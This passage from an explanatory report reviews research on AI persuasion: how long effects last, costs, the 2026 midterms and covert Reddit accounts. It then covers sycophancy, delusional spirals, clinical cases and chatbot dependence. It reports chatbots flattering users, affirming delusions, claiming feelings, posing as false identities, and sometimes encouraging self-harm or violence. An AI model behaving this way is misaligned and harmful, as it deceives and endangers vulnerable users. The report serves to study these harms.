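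This formula must use the immediate effect on people who actually engage, who may differ from survey participants. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared paid survey participants' chats with those of people who had clicked on a social media advert. The survey participants seemed easier to persuade or more willing to engage, so experiments on them may overstate the effect on everyone else.

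### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. A general drift in public opinion can't explain the AI's remaining effect, because the neutral group would have drifted too.

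About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans', but the human figure is too uncertain to show that the AI's effects fade more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effects to fade faster, because opinions formed without much thought tend not to last, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have left little time for thought. They argue that a change lasting for months is unlikely to come from participants simply telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

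In a follow-up about four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these new donations.

Earlier studies followed people for less time and found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 UK experiments, 36–42% of it remained after one month, according to Digi24's *Noii „maeștri” în arta persuasiunii*, a Romanian news report. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that US state colleges charge residents. After five weeks, 57% of its effect on support for such policies remained, a fall from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Its effect on the share of people who supported the tuition policy fell further, from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so less than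 40% remained. A video of a human advocate had nearly the same effect at both times.

If the effect shrank by about 60% every month, as the one-month UK figures suggest, a 13-point effect would fall to about a tenth of a point after five months and almost nothing after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of 1.9 points is well above that. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change disappears quickly and a small part fades much more slowly.

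Some changes of belief may last longer than others. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. One possible reason for the difference is that people can remember why a particular claim is false, while news and party loyalties keep influencing their opinions about policy.

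How long a persuasive effect needs to last depends on when people act on it. In an election campaign, the effect only needs to last until polling day, so a conversation the evening before may matter far more than one months earlier. Changing how a civilisation thinks about its long-term future would require effects that last for decades or keep being renewed.

### How much participation changes the result

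Chen and colleagues also measured how many people will talk to a political chatbot. They ran an advert on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two. Those who "saw" the advert include people who scrolled past without reading it, so these figures don't show how many people considered the offer and refused.

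If the conversations had a lasting effect of 1.9 points, the approached group's average would move by 0.009 × 1.9, or about 0.02 points. If half of a population already used an assistant that argued for one side, the same effect would move the population's average by 0.5 × 1.9, or 0.95 points, more than 50 times as much.

Half is a realistic figure for chatbot use in general, since about half of American adults report using AI chatbots (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). A smaller share of US adults, between 8% and 40% depending on how surveys word the question, has used AI for information about elections, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), a report by researchers at Princeton University.

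| Who takes part | Share of the population | Average lasting change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People who accept a $1 offer in an advert | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| People who use AI for election information, lowest survey figure | 8% | 0.15 |
| People who use AI for election information, highest survey figure | 40% | 0.76 |
| Everyone in a population where half use a slanted assistant | 50% | 0.95 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. They all assume that the AI argues as hard for one side as the systems in the experiments did, which ordinary assistants don't normally do. The 1.9-point estimate is also uncertain, and over its confidence interval the figure in the last row would range from 0.2 to about 1.7. None of the changes translates directly into votes.

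### Why repetition breaks the calculation

People who use an assistant every day have many conversations with it. The effects of those conversations could combine in several ways, which lead to very different estimates of how much people's beliefs change overall.

In the simplest case, the effects add up. Suppose that someone has one conversation a month, that each moves them by E points, and that a share d of any change survives each month. Right after a conversation, the total effect approaches

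E + Ed + Ed² + … = E ÷ (1 − d).

With E = 13 and d = 0.4, this is about 22 points, which falls to about 9 just before the next conversation. A single conversation would leave about 5 points after a month.

But a second conversation that repeats the arguments of the first might only refresh the listener's memory. The effect would then return to 13 points each time and never go higher. People could also get bored or resent the pressure, and later conversations would then do less than the first. Or they might come to trust the assistant, and later conversations would do more. We can't tell from the experiments so far which of these is right.

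Over repeated conversations, an assistant's audience also changes, because users who dislike its slant can switch to another. After a year, its remaining users may agree with it mainly because the others have left. Someone who compared users with non-users would then mistake this sorting for persuasion.

The formula also leaves out opposing messages. Stafford writes in *Language models are persuasive* that anyone an AI persuades in one direction will probably also encounter persuasion in the other, especially during an election campaign. He adds that whatever first led someone to a belief will probably reassert itself after the conversation, which would help to explain the decay in the follow-up studies. This is much less reassuring if the same assistant stays in the person's life and keeps pushing the same way.

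### Attention and the cost of a persuaded voter

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including its good uses, such as helping people to quit smoking.

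Chen and colleagues recruited people for chatbot conversations in three ways and compared the costs with those of a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip. They calculated the cost of persuading one person by dividing the cost of each conversation or viewing by its assumed lasting effect. For example, if a conversation costs $2.64 and increases support by five percentage points, each additional supporter costs $2.64 ÷ 0.05, or about $53.

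| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid participants from the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but this depends heavily on two assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation works as well outside an experiment as in one. For the advert, they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the experimental effect would survive in real life. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and they used the lowest. With the median, the advert's lasting effect would have been 0.7 points and each persuaded person would have cost only about $7. The figures therefore don't establish that chatbots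 are the cheaper way to persuade voters. Also, "persuaded" here means supporting an immigration policy, which is probably easier to achieve than a changed vote.

Campaigns are also limited by how many people they can get to talk to a chatbot. A campaign that talked to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States would gain about 5,500 supporters. Showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters, or one for every 2,300 people who saw it. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as models improved and more people used them.

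The models used were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were only about as persuasive as campaign videos. Later models have been more persuasive. But even if the effect of each conversation tripled, the Meta campaign would gain only about 170,000 supporters from 130 million people, because so few of them would take up the offer.

### What happened in the 2026 US midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were a chance to see whether the persuasive power AI showed in the experiments would also appear in politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of it and found none.

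He starts with advertising. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. He reasons that if the adverts had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This is evidence against a huge effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. Polls miss for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the adverts. If AI persuasion moved the average voter by a few hundredths of a point, or even half a point, the shift would be too small to detect in an election result. AI-generated adverts also don't answer objections or supply 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so their failure is little evidence about what a conversation can do.

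Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant. A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters, and one reported that 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Of those, 10–20% stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand people targeted. The reply rate is about twice the share who took up Chen and colleagues' offer, but the conclusion is much the same. If the texts had a lasting effect of 1.9 points on everyone who replied, they would move the average targeted voter by about 0.03 points. Campaigns also used these texts to hear from voters, not just to persuade them, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported.

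Many more people went to chatbots of their own accord, and the Princeton researchers studied what the chatbots told them. In the last days before the election, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races let a browser extension ask ChatGPT political questions through their accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies, which were not shown the memory setting, then rated how far each answer favoured one party.

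With memory on, answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. Overall, memory changed the slant of answers by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. When the researchers repeated the test a week after the election and asked whom users should have voted for, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026). Most of those 34 answers favoured Democrats. The lean towards the user's own party was a little smaller in the second test and could have been due to chance.

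A slant towards each user's own side would hardly show up in the population calculation. If Democrats move slightly left and Republicans slightly right, the average stays the same while the two groups grow further apart.

Researchers at Yale University found that chatbots recommended candidates far more often in longer conversations. They studied about 2,500 weekly chatbot users in 35 states, who could ask anything about the election, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. The Princeton test used fixed questions, so it may have missed advice that chatbots give only after some discussion. But matching a candidate to a user's existing views is closer to what a voting guide does than to persuasion, and neither team measured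 whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

### Human vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason for doubt in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he argues that people are not naturally gullible. They compare a claim with what they already believe, look at the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. On his account, propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they go against what people already think, and seem powerful mainly because they repeat what their audience was inclined to believe. According to Huxiu, Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who studies AI persuasion, similarly thinks that people may already be close to the limit of how far anyone can persuade them.

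Mercier's account of vigilance fits the failure of mass advertising better than it fits the conversation experiments. Vigilant people still change their minds when they look at reasons that seem good, and an AI that patiently answers every objection gives them such reasons. They are less able to check whether those reasons are true. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could barely do this, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

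Distrust of AI may not help much either. Only about 22% of Americans surveyed by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center had much confidence that AI would give neutral information about candidates, as Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية* reported. Yet Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human, though participants in that experiment had no particular reason to suspect its motives.

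### Covert accounts

A persuader who can't get people to talk to a chatbot could instead send the chatbot where people already talk. Researchers from Zurich tried this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They secretly ran several accounts that used GPT-4o. The accounts seem to have changed people's minds more often than about 98% of the forum's human users did (Linch, 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*). They also lied about who was speaking, posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others.

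Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, because someone who uses AI to manipulate the public will lie too. The experiment also avoided the recruitment problem, since nobody had to agree to talk to an AI. But people on this forum had asked others to change their minds, which is rare elsewhere online. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world, and places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

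Known covert campaigns have done badly. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT for political influence. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far an operation spreads, and that many had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else did. He is equally doubtful about the effect of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, but he bases this on his own impression that such posts convince nobody.

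The known cases may not be typical. OpenAI can detect operations that use its own products, but not those that run an open model on their own computers. An operation that fools its audience is also less likely to attract an investigation than one whose accounts interact only with each other. But Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to demand more proof of identity as AI improves, which would make fake accounts harder to run.

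### Assistants people already use

The case for large effects is stronger for ordinary assistants, because they already have their users' attention. An assistant's provider doesn't have to pay $2.64 for each conversation, and often the users pay the provider.

Long relationships might also make each conversation more persuasive. Chen and colleagues think it very likely that chatbots will become more persuasive as users grow to trust them and feel attached to them, but add that keeping people talking for that long would be expensive for a campaign. This cost would not deter a company whose assistant people already use for work or companionship. There is still little evidence that long relationships make AI more persuasive, since nearly all the experiments used strangers and short sessions.

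Outsiders can influence what these assistants tell people without controlling the models. Run for Something, a left-leaning organisation that helps people run for office in the United States, built a system that tracks what chatbots say about candidates. Consultants now advise candidates to appear on Wikipedia, Reddit and other sites that chatbots draw on. According to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention*, one candidate for a transit board near Denver found that chatbots didn't recognise the race as real, so he arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, a website about elections. This candidate's profiles gave voters useful information, but the same method would work for someone who wanted chatbots to repeat a slanted account.

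### The power of suppliers

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. If access is unequal, the richest campaigns, companies and governments can use the best systems and gain an advantage. If access is equal, influence may pass to the companies that build the systems, because they decide what their models will argue for.

To see how the second could happen, suppose two campaigns use the same model to talk to the same voters, and it is equally persuasive for both. Their effects roughly cancel out. If the supplier then stops the model from arguing for one of them, the other campaign's effect is no longer offset, although both still pay the same price for the same product. Refusing can be right, as when GPT-5.2 argued against conspiracy theories that researchers had told it to promote. But someone at the company has to decide which views the model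 should refuse to promote, and the public has little say.

Suppliers also choose the sources that their assistants use. OpenAI had built Democracy Works, a provider of official voting information, into ChatGPT. Before the midterms, ChatGPT cited Democracy Works in 78% of its answers to the Princeton researchers' questions about how to vote. A week after the election, it no longer cited Democracy Works in any of them. Removing a voting guide after the vote is innocuous, but the change shows how quickly the sources behind an assistant's advice can change for all its users.

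Competition limits this power, since people can move to another assistant if they notice a slant. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents. Well-informed assistants could correct misleading claims that people would otherwise believe. Whether the public ends up better informed depends partly on what AI replaces, because much human political advocacy is misleading too.

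A slant is hard for users to notice because each sees only their own conversations and can't tell whether the assistant would have given someone else a different answer. The Princeton researchers could detect the small slant in ChatGPT's answers only because they collected thousands of responses from many accounts and compared those to the same questions under different settings.

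## How conversations with AI can harm a person's mental health

The persuaders in the experiments so far had a goal, such as winning support for a policy or raising money for charity. In most of the psychological harm people have reported from chatbots, nobody had instructed the chatbot to change the user's mind. A user arrives with a suspicion, a grand idea or a feeling of hopelessness, and the chatbot strengthens it by agreeing.

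This still counts as persuasion, since it changes what someone believes through communication, but it takes little skill. A flatterer doesn't need good arguments if the listener already leans towards the conclusion. A much less capable chatbot could cause the same harms, so they don't show that AI systems are becoming super-persuasive. They are more relevant to how far someone's beliefs can move over months of conversation with the same system, which short experiments with strangers left open.

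### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It comes largely from training, because developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate a reply higher when it agrees with them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

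The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends.

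| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right (points) | Effect on willingness to make amends (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply supposedly from an AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real disputes, but still clear. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

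These figures compare approval with disapproval, so they don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues added a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), using a second step to remove any approving language from its replies. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person than those who used the neutral one, and no worse at seeing that person's point of view. The two teams measured different things, but criticism may well explain part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

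In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than a neutral one did. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and asked those with a chatbot to discuss personal matters with it 12 times in three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ in mood or in how much time they spent with other people. The researchers think users of the sycophantic chatbot began to expect more of their friends and family, because the chatbot seemed to understand them almost as well and took much less effort to talk to.

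### How a delusional spiral develops

A delusional spiral is a loop in which a user's false belief grows stronger as a chatbot repeatedly affirms it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

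A spiral like this has five steps, although real cases may skip or repeat some of them.

1. The user mentions a tentative belief.
2. The chatbot affirms it, and often adds something to it.
3. The user takes the affirmation as evidence and becomes more confident.
4. The user's prompts become more extreme, and the chatbot affirms those too.
5. The user withdraws from people who disagree, which leaves the chatbot as the main source of feedback.

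*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of such conversations. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers used a language model to check each message for features such as suicidal thoughts or a claim that the chatbot was conscious. In a sample that the researchers also labelled themselves, the model's label matched the one most of them chose 78% of the time.

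The second step is easy to see in the logs. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, though the paper also gives the figure as more than 80%. When one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this a huge opportunity for AI research and philosophy and offered to explore it further. The chatbot helps form the belief that results from such a conversation, even if the user had the idea first.

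One log shows how the fourth step can work. A user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then told the user that they had built a kind of consciousness. Each new prompt contained ideas from the chatbot's previous reply, so the chatbot was in effect agreeing with what it had already said.

Attachment often accompanied the delusions. All 19 users treated the chatbot as conscious at some point, and in 18 of the logs it claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as conscious. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within its next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may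 have become romantic.

The chatbots also responded inconsistently in emergencies. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts about other people, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases, though one passage of the paper gives the figure as 17%.

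Moore and colleagues can't tell us how unusual this is, because they studied only people who reported harm and left out logs with no sign of delusions. Ordinary chatbot conversations are often sycophantic too, so the high rate of sycophancy in these logs does not show that it caused the delusions. To test that, researchers would need to compare these logs with those of people who talked to chatbots just as much and stayed well.

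### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

It is tempting to assume that only gullible people fall into a spiral. Chandra and colleagues challenge this with a mathematical model of a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for how strongly evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × P(reply if the belief is true) ÷ P(reply if the belief is false).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague is spying on her, which is odds of 1 to 9. She asks a chatbot, and it agrees that the colleague's behaviour is suspicious. If she assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when the suspicion is correct as when it is wrong, each agreement doubles her odds. The first raises them to 2 to 9, or about 18%, and four more raise them to 32 to 9, or about 78%.

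If she knows that the chatbot always agrees, its agreement should not change her belief. The chance of agreement is then 100% whether or not her colleague is spying, so each agreement multiplies the odds by one and her belief stays at 10%. Her arithmetic is correct in both cases, but in the first she mistakenly treats the chatbot's agreement as information about her colleague.

The published model is more complex. The user starts out 50% confident in each of two possible answers to a question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states one answer at random, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer, and tells her about one of them. When its reply is impartial, it picks the fact at random and reports it truthfully. When its reply is sycophantic, it gives whatever claim best supports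 the answer she just stated, even if it has to invent it.

Each reply multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5 instead of 2, since 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5. To go from 50% to 99% confidence, the user needs 12 more replies on one side than on the other. The chatbot favours neither answer and will support the true one if she states it. But once chance has moved her a little towards one answer, she states it more often and receives more support for it.

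Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident in the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and happened in half of the conversations when all were. A chatbot that made random false claims misled fewer users than one whose false claims agreed with them, so the agreement added to the harm done by the falsehoods.

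The researchers then tested two possible remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from making anything up. This helped, but the chatbot could still choose which fact to mention. At least one of the two facts points to the wrong answer in 64% of rounds (1 − (3/5)² = 0.64), so a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can support a user's wrong answer with a real fact that often. An impartial chatbot would do so only 40% of the time. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, a chatbot could also mislead people in real conversations with mostly accurate claims.

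The second remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how often, so she had to estimate this from its replies while also trying to answer the original question. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the risk fell because constant agreement is easy to notice. Some risk remained with both remedies together, and carefully chosen truths misled the informed user more often than false claims did, probably because she found them harder to detect.

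Careful reasoners are still in much less danger than trusting ones. If the user correctly understands how the chatbot behaves and is unsure only how often it flatters, her risk of ever becoming 99% confident in the false answer is at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. This is because evidence favouring a false answer by 99 to 1 can arise by chance at most about once in 99 times. Chandra and colleagues accept that the increases are small in some cases, but reply that even a small increase could affect many people if hundreds of millions use chatbots.

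Real users who suspect flattery may do worse than the model's informed user. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to spiral. On the other hand, the simulated user hears only from the chatbot throughout, while a real person might not become that isolated until the end of a spiral. A friend who disagreed could interrupt the loop. The model shows that sycophancy is enough to produce a spiral under these assumptions, but it can't show what caused any particular person's delusion.

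### Clinical reports of psychosis and mania

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Delusions are one sign of psychosis, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. News reports often use the term "AI psychosis", but Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", a broader term that names a symptom instead of a diagnosis.

The clinical evidence is still thin. Moore and colleagues report that Olsen and colleagues searched a large collection of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. CFG's think-tank report *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which had repeatedly validated the idea. When Chandra and colleagues wrote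 their paper, a support organisation called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals.

These reports show that some people became seriously unwell while using chatbots heavily, and that the chatbots affirmed their beliefs. This makes it plausible that the chatbots helped cause their illness, especially if the chatbots affirmed a belief before the person firmly held it. But the same facts could be explained in several other ways.

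The illness may have come before the heavy chatbot use. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and mood in which people often sleep little, talk a great deal and feel that they have an important mission. Someone entering a manic episode could easily spend whole nights developing a grand theory with a chatbot. Their family would see the heavy use and the illness appear together, and might reasonably blame the chatbot for both.

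A chatbot might also shape the content of a delusion without causing the illness. People have long included new technology in their delusions. A 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them through invisible wires. Some patients who now believe that a chatbot is conscious might have had a different delusion in an earlier decade.

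Clinicians record chatbot use in case notes only if they ask about it or the patient brings it up, and they are more likely to ask once they have read about AI psychosis. A series of harmed patients also leaves out people whose chatbot calmed them down or sent them to a doctor. So we can't tell from the 38 cases whether chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis, or by how much.

Dated chat logs and sleep records would provide better evidence, because they could show whether someone's beliefs changed before or after their chatbot use increased. It would also help to know whether symptoms eased when people stopped using the chatbot and returned when they started again, though a doctor could not ethically ask a patient to restart. Even this would not be conclusive, because patients often start medication when they give up the chatbot.

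A chatbot might partly cause a psychotic episode by bringing it on sooner than it would otherwise have happened, or by turning a mild episode into a severe one. Either would harm the patient, but neither would mean that chatbots can make any healthy person psychotic.

### Loneliness and emotional dependence

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that displaces other relationships or is hard to stop. Interviews and diaries can show what this dependence is like. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant felt sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. Another had just told his AI companion that his wife was cheating on him, and it replied by asking his name. Randomised trials can test whether chatbots make people lonelier or whether lonely people turn to chatbots. Researchers can run such trials because weeks of ordinary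 chatbot use are unlikely to harm most people.

In the best-known trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants decided how much longer than five minutes to use it.

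| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily time with the chatbot | Expressive voice compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | −0.05 | +0.03 (could be chance) |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

The links with daily time in the third column attracted the most attention, since people who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign usage time at random. They adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, but this could not account for later events. For example, a break-up in the second week might have made a participant lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

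The differences in the last column do come from random assignment. At the same amount of use, people with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, which goes against the common fear that a more humanlike chatbot is worse. However, the advantages of voice shrank or disappeared among heavy users. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics they chose freely, by 0.03 points, but also less dependent, by 0.06. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

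Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included a control group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their social lives, but this is a correlation, and the impact could be good or bad. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

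*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, which varied how hard the AI tried to form a relationship by directly altering the model's internal activity. The settings ranged from cold and formal to warm, where the model joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed an interest in the user's life. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings for conversations every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 to a single conversation.

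The warmer models made people more attached. Compared with the colder models, they raised people's sadness when conversations ended by 6.0 points on a 0–100 scale and their feeling that the AI understood them by 10.3 points. People at first found the warmer models 11 points more engaging, but the difference fell to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Over the same month, participants grew sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the early stages of dependence, when people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

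Four weeks of using the model had no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health, but that isn't evidence of harm. Attachment can be harmless, and participants' sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access to the model.

People who discussed emotional matters also relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, by 8.6 points, and the difference grew over the month. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, however, personal topics reduced dependence compared with conversations on any topic. The results may differ because people who could choose their topics chose the ones they most wanted to come back to.

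Personalisation, which people often expect to create strong bonds, again had little effect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations or knew the user's answers to a long personal questionnaire. Users' views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mainly because they kept talking to it, whether or not it was personalised. However, the study lasted only five days, while some people use AI companions for years.

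Experiments like this trial may underestimate harm. During the pilot, the researchers noticed that the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions to prevent this before the main trial. This was the right thing to do for the participants, but it meant that the main trial tested a safer chatbot than the one the researchers started with.

The evidence on longer periods is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the heavy dropout, but the correction depends on assumptions about the people who left. Some users may also have sought out a companion because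 their human relationships were failing.

A single conversation, by contrast, can relieve loneliness. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who had just talked to a companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 in a control group, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. If the relief wears off, this is compatible with the findings of no effect over several weeks. A person who feels better for an hour after each conversation has a good reason to return, and could become dependent without being any less lonely after a month.

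Together, the trials make it unlikely that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day seriously harms the average adult's mental health within a month. They provide little evidence about rare, severe harm. If one user in 10,000 developed a delusional spiral, a trial with 2,000 participants would probably include no cases. CFG argues more generally that averages hide severe harm to particular people, and that only the AI companies have the data to find it. This is a fair criticism of the trials, but we would also see a small average effect if severe harm were extremely rare.

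### What deliberate optimisation could add

No chatbot in these trials was trained to keep people talking as long as possible or to strengthen a belief that someone else had chosen. The claim that such training would worsen the harms is therefore an inference, though some evidence supports it at each step of the spiral.

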